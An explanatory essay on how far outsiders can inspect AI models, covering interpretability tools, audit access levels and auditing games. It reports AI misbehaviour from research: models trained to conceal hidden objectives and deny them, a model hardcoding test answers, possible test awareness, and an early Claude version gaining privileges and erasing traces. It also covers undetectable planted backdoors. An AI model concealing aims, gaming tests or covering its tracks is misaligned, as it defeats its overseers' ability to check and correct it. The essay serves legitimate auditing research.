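# Inspectable AI weights, developer-controlled access and what outsiders can see

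## The claim that AI can be fully inspected

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights and the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, together determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file can copy it, read it and test the model as often as they like, so some people conclude that AI is more open to examination than a human mind or institution could be. But the companies that build the strongest models mostly keep the file private and decide who else may examine the model and how closely. How fully AI can be inspected depends first on what the numbers are.

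### Weights and activations

A model calculates only with numbers, so software first cuts the user's text into short pieces (tokens) and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers containing many simple units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum. In symbols,

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

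where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's and b are weights, and f is the rule, for example "replace a negative sum with zero". The result, a, is an activation. Take a unit with two weights, 3 and −1, and with b at zero. Inputs of 1 and 2 give 3 − 2 = 1, and the unit passes on 1. Lower the first input to 0.5 and the sum is −0.5, so the unit passes on zero. Real models include other kinds of step, but those are arithmetic too. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

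The weights stay the same for every user and every question until the developer trains the model further. Activations are computed for one input, and the computer normally discards them afterwards. A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them in small steps, using a very large amount of text, until the outputs score well on a measure the developer has chosen.

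Someone who holds a model's weights can run experiments that cannot be run on people. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application. If the holder turns off random token selection and submits the same application again, the model gives the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The holder can then change only the applicant's first name and run it again. They can save every activation from both versions and compare them, or overwrite one activation partway through a run and see whether the recommendation changes. Answering questions does not alter the weights, so every trial, including those on copies, tests the same model.

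### The white-box argument and the reply to it

Software testers call a system a black box if they can see only its inputs and outputs, and a white box if they can also see its internal workings. Nora Belrose, who led interpretability research (the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activations) at the non-profit EleutherAI, made what she called the white box argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, and almost all of their activity is hidden because scanners detect only blood flow and broad electrical patterns, and electrodes reach only a tiny fraction of the cells. With an artificial neural network, Belrose wrote, "we have full read-write access to their internals". Later that year, she and Quintin Pope developed the argument in the essay "AI is easy to control". In a passage that the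 AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they add that experimenters can reset the AI's memory between trials, so it cannot adapt to them as a human subject would.

The contrast also applies to organisations. No investigator can rerun a board meeting with one director absent, or recover what the directors thought but left out of the minutes.

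The main reply came quickly from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about the control of advanced AI. He wrote in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that there is a "huge gap" between having the weights and understanding what goes on inside. Pope answered in the comments that Soares had missed the point, which concerned optimisation and had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Backpropagation, a standard algorithm, calculates which way to adjust each weight in a network to improve a given score, and nothing similar exists for a brain. Pope argued that this gives developers better control even when the person using the method "has no idea how the system functions internally".

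Pope's answer matters to anyone who uses the argument to show that AI is open to scrutiny, because he and Belrose were instead defending the claim that a developer can shape a model. That power does not help a journalist or regulator find out whether the model does what the developer says. Belrose also wrote that people can "analyze and manipulate" computer programs however they want at essentially no cost. This is roughly true of manipulating a neural network, but far from true of analysing one.

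Byrnes gives the example of a language model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. A satisfying explanation of why it didn't output "banana" might take decades of work. If an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably find out why fairly soon, and Linux programmers can often explain an oddity in the operating system in minutes. Byrnes agrees that anyone with the model can view all its weights and activations, but thinks neither this access nor the difficulty of explanation settles much alone. "Decades" was a rough guess, and the tools have improved since 2023. But Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, still wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Part of the reason is that single units rarely stand for single ideas. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* compares them to letters of the alphabet,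 which mean almost nothing until they combine, and adds that nobody yet knows how the units fit together.

An experiment on a computer chip gives this reply some empirical support. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor of several early home computers, as if it were a brain. A simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. In one test they removed the transistors one at a time. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game, so an incautious researcher might have announced the discovery of a "Donkey Kong transistor".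 That would have been wrong, because the transistors perform simple operations, such as addition, that any game may use. Even with complete access and freedom to intervene, these methods did not reveal how the chip works, which computer science students learn as undergraduates. The result counts against those particular methods but does not prove that no method could succeed. Researchers studying a neural network also have backpropagation, which Jonas and Kording did not. On the other hand, engineers designed the chip and can say what a correct explanation looks like, whereas nobody designed the inner workings of a language model.

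Some experts think this matters less than it seems. Fortune (2025) reports the view that human minds are often inscrutable too, and people rely on them every day. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, warned in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. These seem to be sound reasons for using a model that nobody fully understands. But they don't support the claim that AI is unusually open, because they rely on watching what the model does, and people can also watch what other people and firms do.

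### Inspectable and legible

Inspectability and legibility have been conflated here. A thing is inspectable if someone who holds it can examine it, whether or not they understand what they find. It is legible to an outsider, meaning anyone the developer does not employ, if that person understands it well enough to check a claim about it or predict its behavior.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, uses the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity. On this definition, a system is opaque only to a particular agent at a particular time, when that agent does not know all the elements relevant to explaining what the system does. Which elements are relevant depends on the agent's job. Zednik imagines a bank that uses machine learning to assess loans. The teller has to know what to type into each field and which output to pass on. The engineer has to know the variables that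 lie between input and output. An examiner from a regulator has to establish whether the system obeys privacy and anti-discrimination law. A printout of the weights would be almost useless to the examiner, because the patterns that explain a network's behaviour often do not correspond to individual weights.

A model can have open weights or be legible without having both properties. A closed model, whose weights stay with the developer and which others can use only through a service, may still be legible on a narrow point. For example, a customer who sends it ten thousand requests for malware can check a claimed refusal rate for such requests without seeing the weights. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, may be illegible on the point somebody cares about, such as whether it will behave differently when a rare phrase appears in the prompt.

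### Four kinds of access

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends heavily on what the developer shares. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms for levels of access from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for information about how the developer made and deployed the model.

| Access | What the outsider gets | A question it can answer |
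|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Does the model refuse these thousand requests for help with a cyberattack? |
| Grey-box | Also some internals, such as token probabilities or some activations | When the model refused, how probable was a different reply? |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further) | Does the model internally distinguish conservative users from liberal ones? |
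| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, technical help | Did the developer train the model on this copyrighted novel? |

White-box access includes everything in the two rows above it. Outside-the-box access is separate, and an outsider could in principle have a great deal of it without being able to prompt the model.

The question about conservative and liberal users comes from Casper and colleagues, who use it to show what white-box access adds. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can look for pandering in many conversations, but without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can rule it out. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably has no such distinction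 to act on. That is better evidence than many replies that show no pandering, although Casper and colleagues concede that these techniques are imperfect. They also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

Papers differ somewhat on what each access level includes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classes custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, while Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* also classes a view of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering, as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows it within black-box access. The latter paper also treats access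 to the model, information about the model and the time allowed as separate. That seems right, since an evaluator may learn less from two days of full access than from two months with a plain interface. A label such as "grey-box" is therefore not very informative unless the evaluator also lists what the developer provided and for how long.

### Outsiders and the conditions they need

Outsiders differ in how much of a model they can inspect. Members of the public can use the product and read what the developer publishes, but otherwise depend on other people's findings. Academics bring more skill to the same interface, can examine the internals of open-weight models, and normally decide for themselves what to publish. However, Brundage and colleagues point out that some security research breaks the terms of use, and that the people who do it need legal protection. Contracted evaluators, such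 as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, may see a model before release and learn things the public does not. Their contracts are individually negotiated, and the developer can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

Unlike these other outsiders, regulators and courts may be able to compel disclosure. A regulator can demand the information a statute entitles it to, but may have to keep it confidential. A court sees only the evidence that the parties must produce once somebody has brought a case. Casper and colleagues note that European liability rules may require such disclosure so that people who claim damages can argue their case. An agency or a judge could therefore learn something about a model that other outsiders cannot.

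Whoever the outsider is, getting from a file of numbers to a checked claim about a product takes five things:

1. **The outsider can get the object.** For a closed model this means the weights themselves or some controlled access to them.
2. **The outsider can read it.** The tools have to turn weights, activations or outputs into an answer to the question at hand, and the outsider needs the skill, computing power and time to use them.
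3. **The outsider knows what surrounds it.** A commercial product wraps the model in hidden instructions and filters. With black-box access alone, an auditor cannot study those filters separately, so a refusal may come from the model or from another program that screened the request.
4. **The outsider knows it is the deployed one.** Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes substitute weaker or compressed models when demand is high, without telling evaluators.
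5. **The outsider may report what was found.** An evaluator who understands a model perfectly and may not say so has made it legible to nobody else.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others are met. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has its weights and is usually free to publish what they find. But they may be unable to interpret the weights, and they do not know whether a company selling access to the model has altered it first.

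Many institutions outside AI would also struggle to meet the same demands. Outsiders see a bank or a drug manufacturer indirectly, through records that employees wrote and that can be incomplete or false, although the law often sets which records the firm must keep and who may ask for them. A view is mediated when it depends on the inspected party's choices about what to show, to whom, when and in what form. Outsiders' views of AI developers and of regulated firms are both mediated to some extent. It remains unsettled whether outsiders depend more on the developer for their view of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, than they depend on a regulated firm for their view of its records.

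## What can be read from weights and activations

Researchers studying what a model is doing usually run it on some text, save the activations and look for patterns in them. They seldom start from the weights. At each layer, a language model produces a list of activations for every token, often thousands of numbers long, and the main reading tools all take these lists as input. Their output ranges from a single score to several paragraphs of English, and the tools with the most readable output are also the hardest to check.

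### Linear probes

A researcher who wants to know whether a model separates true statements from false ones can run it on a few hundred statements they already know to be true or false, and save the list of activations, h, at the end of each. They then fit a linear probe, which is one multiplier for each activation, so that the weighted sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe also sorts new statements correctly, the activations contain information that separates true statements from false ones, and a weighted sum can extract it.

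A probe is so simple that it can hardly fabricate a result, but it can still mislead. If the true statements in the sample happened to be longer than the false ones, the probe may be measuring length. Even a probe that measures the right thing doesn't show that the model uses it. Each probe also answers only the one question its labelled examples cover. Probes can also stop working as a model changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes did little better than chance within 1,500 steps of further training. The information had survived, and correcting for the shift in the activations restored the probes. But an auditor can't assume that a probe that worked on one version of a product will work on the next.

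### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to list whatever is there. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the usual hypothesis about why single units are so hard to interpret: a layer represents more concepts, or features, than it has units, so the features overlap and each unit takes part in many of them. The SAE is an extra network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activations as a sum of features:

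h ≈ c + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, a fixed list of numbers as long as h, that stands for one feature. Each s is the strength of that feature in this particular h, and is zero or positive. The constant c is the same for every input. The number of features, m, can be many times the length of h. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule that computes the strengths, to make the following loss as small as possible over a very large number of saved activations:

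loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt list, the right-hand side of the first formula, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is its squared distance from the original, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. The other term is a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, a number the researcher sets. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so each activation becomes a sum of only a few features.

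Suppose a layer has just two activations, h = (3, 4), c is zero, and the dictionary has three features that somebody has labelled "legal language", (1, 0), "French", (0, 1), and "apology", (0.6, 0.8). Three units of legal language plus four of French rebuild h exactly, and so do five units of apology. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for legal language plus French and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for apology. (Lowering the apology strength to 4.95 reduces the loss to 0.4975, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small error, so SAEs of this kind tend to understate strengths.) Apology has the lower loss because it is the shorter description, but the loss can't show whether the model itself treats the activation as an apology.

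Short descriptions do often turn out to be meaningful. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, who applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), reported that its features were easier to interpret than the directions other methods found. But a person or another model has to label each feature afterwards, by looking at the texts in which it is strongest and writing down what they have in common. Labels are usually tested by checking whether they predict where the feature will be active in new text. Šekrst and Geld point out that a label can pass this test by naming something that merely accompanies what the feature does.

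Researchers get better evidence by intervening on features. Šekrst and Geld use a 2025 Anthropic experiment as their benchmark. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put a California feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the label had been wrong, the swap would presumably have had a different effect. However, the features belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate Claude with its parts visible, so the explanation applies to Claude only to the extent that the imitation is accurate. Analyzing each prompt also took a great deal of human work.

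### The field's view of itself in 2025

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, listed many unsolved problems, including that SAEs lost too much information when reconstructing activations and that the field had no settled way to check whether an explanation was right.

Two months later the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes on SAE features, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. The test was fair, but the task suits probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. The result is weaker evidence about whether an SAE can reveal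 something nobody suspected. In December 2025 the team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, setting aside the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network in favour of whatever methods work on practical tasks.

Dario Amodei was more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he imagined something like a medical scan for AI and bet that the field would develop one within five to ten years. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

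### Tools that answer in words

Much of the change since then comes from using language models to read activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, the oracle, to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. The researcher runs the target model on some text, saves the activations, and writes the oracle a prompt containing a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the placeholders, the software adds the saved activations to the oracle's own at an early layer, and the oracle answers in plain English. It learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about the instructions that the target model had received, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle must give the words just before or after the saved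 activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracle could find something that was not in the text, using models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also fine-tuned models on the biographies of a hundred invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. On the open-weight models, it correctly identified details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, although the models themselves could answer such questions more than 80% of the time. The oracle never learned to express doubt, so it tends to give an answer even when it has little evidence.

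A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle that a researcher asks whether a model takes the user for a Russian speaker may simply find that plausible. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), the subject of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, works without a question. It makes a round trip from activation to text and back:

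1. The target model processes a text, and the software saves the activations h for one token at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The *activation verbalizer*, a modified copy of the target model, receives h in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of under 500 tokens.
3. The *activation reconstructor*, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the description and produces its own list, ĥ.
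4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect NLA would score 1, and one that always returned the average would score 0. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

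This objective does not require the text to be in English or to be true. In early runs that began from plain copies of the model, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while the score kept rising. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, and first trained both halves on its summaries. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post of May 2026, reasonably concludes that the inner-monologue voice is partly Opus 4.5's idea of how a thinking model would sound.

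The results can still be useful as guesses, and in two cases other evidence confirmed them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, well before any obvious clue in the message. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. In the other case, the descriptions suggested that the model had planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

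NLAs also take a lot of compute. They generate hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, so the team found it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Each NLA also reads only one layer. In one experiment, an NLA two-thirds of the way through the network missed a planted idea that another NLA, just before the middle, detected.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

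The best-known NLA finding concerns safety tests. Developers often test a model in invented situations, and a model that recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than in ordinary use. Models sometimes write this suspicion in their chain of thought, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to catch the cases where they don't. They picked 50 random tokens from Claude Opus 4.6's response in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activations at each one. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if a grading model judged that any of the 50 descriptions did.

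Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the method flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and under 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on them. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the method flagged 16%, although Claude never voiced any suspicion there.

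Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged. Adding a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations raised it, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The measure gave few false alarms, flagging two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. But it can also miss awareness. In a scenario that tempts Claude to blackmail an engineer, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Claude openly said it suspected a test. The 26% figure also depends on the rule that one description in 50 is enough, and the team recommends using the measure only to compare one test with another.

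Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. They doubt that anyone has shown it to be a belief about being tested, because a state that registered artificial prompts or the layout of a benchmark would have changed in the same way. The grading partly supports this objection, since for SWE-bench it counted the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, and a model could recognise a benchmark's format without suspecting that anyone is watching. The gap between 26% and under 1% is therefore good evidence that Claude's activations distinguish benchmark problems from real work, but weaker evidence that Claude behaves differently because of that distinction.

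### The dispute over ground truth

NLA descriptions contain many plainly false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the research training programme MATS, found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% of its claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

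A description can rebuild an activation well and still be wrong, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description with two claims about a state: that it responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, so the second, which is the one an auditor would care about, could be true, false or missing with little effect on the score. Similarly, two quite different readings of the toy SAE's activation rebuilt it perfectly.

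The MATS researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one NLA from Claude's ordinary summaries and another from summaries they had told Claude to make false. The two NLAs' final reconstruction scores were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68. A grader found that the text supported 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims and 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the ordinary NLA's figure from 21%. The reconstruction scores may be close partly because both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly, which seems to account for much of the reconstruction. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for the same model. The reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto calls this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive.

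Defenders can reply that Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and can correctly point out that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better on truth. But that NLA has a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which tends to support the critics' view that the score is a poor guide to truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on single sentences. They look for themes that recur across many tokens and seek confirmation by another method. They also found, though the pattern was noisy, that deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld answer that true claims about a text would naturally lie closer to the activation on average, and that all the deleted claims were about the text, not the model's reasoning. Their more serious complaint is that confirmation is easiest to get where it matters least. Investigators can track down a fault in the training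 data, but they may have no independent way to check for a hidden aim in a commercial model.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can read information in a model's activations that isn't in the text. Some critics suspect that the verbalizer only works out roughly what the model was reading and writes a plausible commentary, but NLAs have also named secret words that models were trained to hide and that don't appear in the text. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs built for four ordinary models named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in twelve fine-tuned copies that were hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow". In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used an NLA to describe the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered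 the word for most of the models they tried. However, a single word planted by narrow training is probably much easier to find than a motive that nobody intended to train.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, another small open-weight model, some harder questions with known answers: the native language of an essay's writer, the age group of a blogger and the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself, so the descriptions had brought out information that the model held but couldn't report. The NLAs helped less in telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores on that question stopped improving early in training, perhaps because activations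 hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Bazzani and Mossing also had some success in reducing false statements. In a short final phase of training, a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, with little harm to most other abilities. When they applied the same pressure throughout training, the descriptions became vague. This kind of judge can check an NLA's claims about the text but not those about the model's reasons, and claims about reasons might not improve at the same rate.

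On this evidence, an NLA is useful for finding leads, but its descriptions are not reliable evidence. Anthropic uses NLAs to find leads, and Bazzani and Mossing describe them as common in audits before a model's release. In one investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain privileges on a computer system and then removed the traces. The NLA's descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. No tool of early 2025 could have provided that much in readable form. NLAs are still some way short of Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most problems. It would also be hard to know when a developer had reached that goal, because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model to compare with the ones the tools find.

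### A theoretical limit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may hold some information that it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, a behaviour planted to appear only on a particular input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a behaviour that no efficient test will detect, even with the full weights. Inspection therefore can't be guaranteed to find every planted behaviour. However, the proof concerns deliberate planting in fairly simple networks, and it doesn't imply that ordinary models contain such behaviours or that their ordinary faults are undetectable.

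Some sceptics go further and argue that faithful explanations must grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, describes this position. No comparable proof supports it. The Texas experiment produced a short, useful explanation of one answer from a very complex model, but it doesn't show how many answers have explanations that short.

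### Who has the tools

All of these tools need activations, and an NLA also needs copies of the model. For a closed model, mainly the developer's staff have both. When Karvonen and colleagues studied activation oracles on Claude Haiku 3.5, among other models, three co-authors at Anthropic ran all the experiments on it. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, but it has released trained NLAs only for open-weight models.

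Outside experts may get a closer look if the developer invites them. In 2026 Anthropic researchers reported finding what they call a "J-space" in Claude's middle layers, a part of the model's internal state whose contents it can report. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compared it with a theory of human consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They based their commentary on several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, and the company was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. By contrast, readers of the 26% figure can study the method and try it on an open-weight model, but they can't rerun the measurement on Claude unless Anthropic gives them access to its activations.

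## How much internal access adds to an audit

Researchers can test whether access to activations or weights would help an outsider by running auditing games, in which they plant a behaviour in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. They can give some investigators more access than others. More access has sometimes decided the outcome and sometimes made no difference, and the access that helped was often not the ability to read activations.

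### Finding a planted behaviour

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the biases of its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated had the weights and the training data, and they all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

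The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data. We can't tell from the game how much each contributed, because every team had either both or neither. The data may have mattered a great deal, since Marks and colleagues planted the objective partly by training the model on invented documents that described the grader's biases. A team with those documents might have found the answer by searching the text, without examining any activations. Training data is outside-the-box access, and an auditor who receives the weights without it is in a weaker position than the winning teams were. The game is good evidence that ordinary prompting can miss a concealed objective, though it shows little about what the weights alone would have added.

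*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later compared tools more carefully, without giving any auditor the training data. It replaced the human teams with an AI agent, so the game could be repeated thousands of times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. Each copy was then trained not to admit to the behaviour, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. Combining the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

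The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. Each run ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which reached 58.0%, was black-box. A second model wrote many varied openings in plain text, without the usual chat formatting, and the target continued them. A similar tool that made the target write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2%, and another that supplied the first words of the target's reply reached 51.6%. When the investigator had to write the openings itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat.

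Tools that used activations modestly raised the average success rate, from 40.2% to 46.9%, on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One tool, which shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced the success rate across the whole set to 22.3%. The models began reporting faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

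This does not show that black-box access is enough. Most of the best tool's lead came from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80% of the time, presumably because a model that continues plain text tends to reproduce the documents it has learned. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A person using an ordinary chat window also can't supply the first words of a reply or remove the chat format.

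The investigator's weaknesses account for some of the results. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder gave the investigator a useful clue, features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. A stronger investigator might close some of it, so the white-box figures reflect Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator as much as the value of activations.

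### When the model explains itself

A white-box tool can also look useful when prompting the model in the right way would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this problem. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some copies learned to explain their decisions accurately, some were trained without explanations, and some learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts.

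The auditor, a pair of OpenAI models, received ten of the audited model's decisions and usually the output of one tool, then predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the percentage the auditor predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had besides ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
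| Best gradient method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

A white-box gradient method works backwards through the network to estimate how strongly each fact pushed the answer towards yes or no. In every column, it did better than using the decisions alone. But asking the model for explanations worked even better when those explanations were true, so the gradient method helped only when they were missing or false. Most of the figures have a margin of about two points either way, so a gain of four or five points is real but small. The other white-box methods, including the sparse autoencoder, gave no reliable improvement.

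Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any white-box tool can add:

(best accuracy with the tool) − (best accuracy without it) ≤ √(½ · I)

Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output adds about the model's next decision, given the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. If the output adds 0.02 nats, even a perfect auditor gains at most √0.01 = 0.1, or ten percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, both I and the gain are zero. The inequality applies to any model, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether to trust an explanation.

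The failed tools did pick up some information. Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores that each method gave to the facts. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained over half the variation in the best gradient method's scores, but only about 2% for the logit lens, which translates activations into the words the model is closest to predicting. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens's scores depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens mostly picked up what the model had read, while the gradient method picked up what the model did with it. This matters when negotiating access, because an interface that returns activations but can't compute gradients would rule out the only kind of tool that helped here. However, these were very small models following artificial rules, and nobody knows whether the ranking holds for large ones.

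### Models that underperform on purpose

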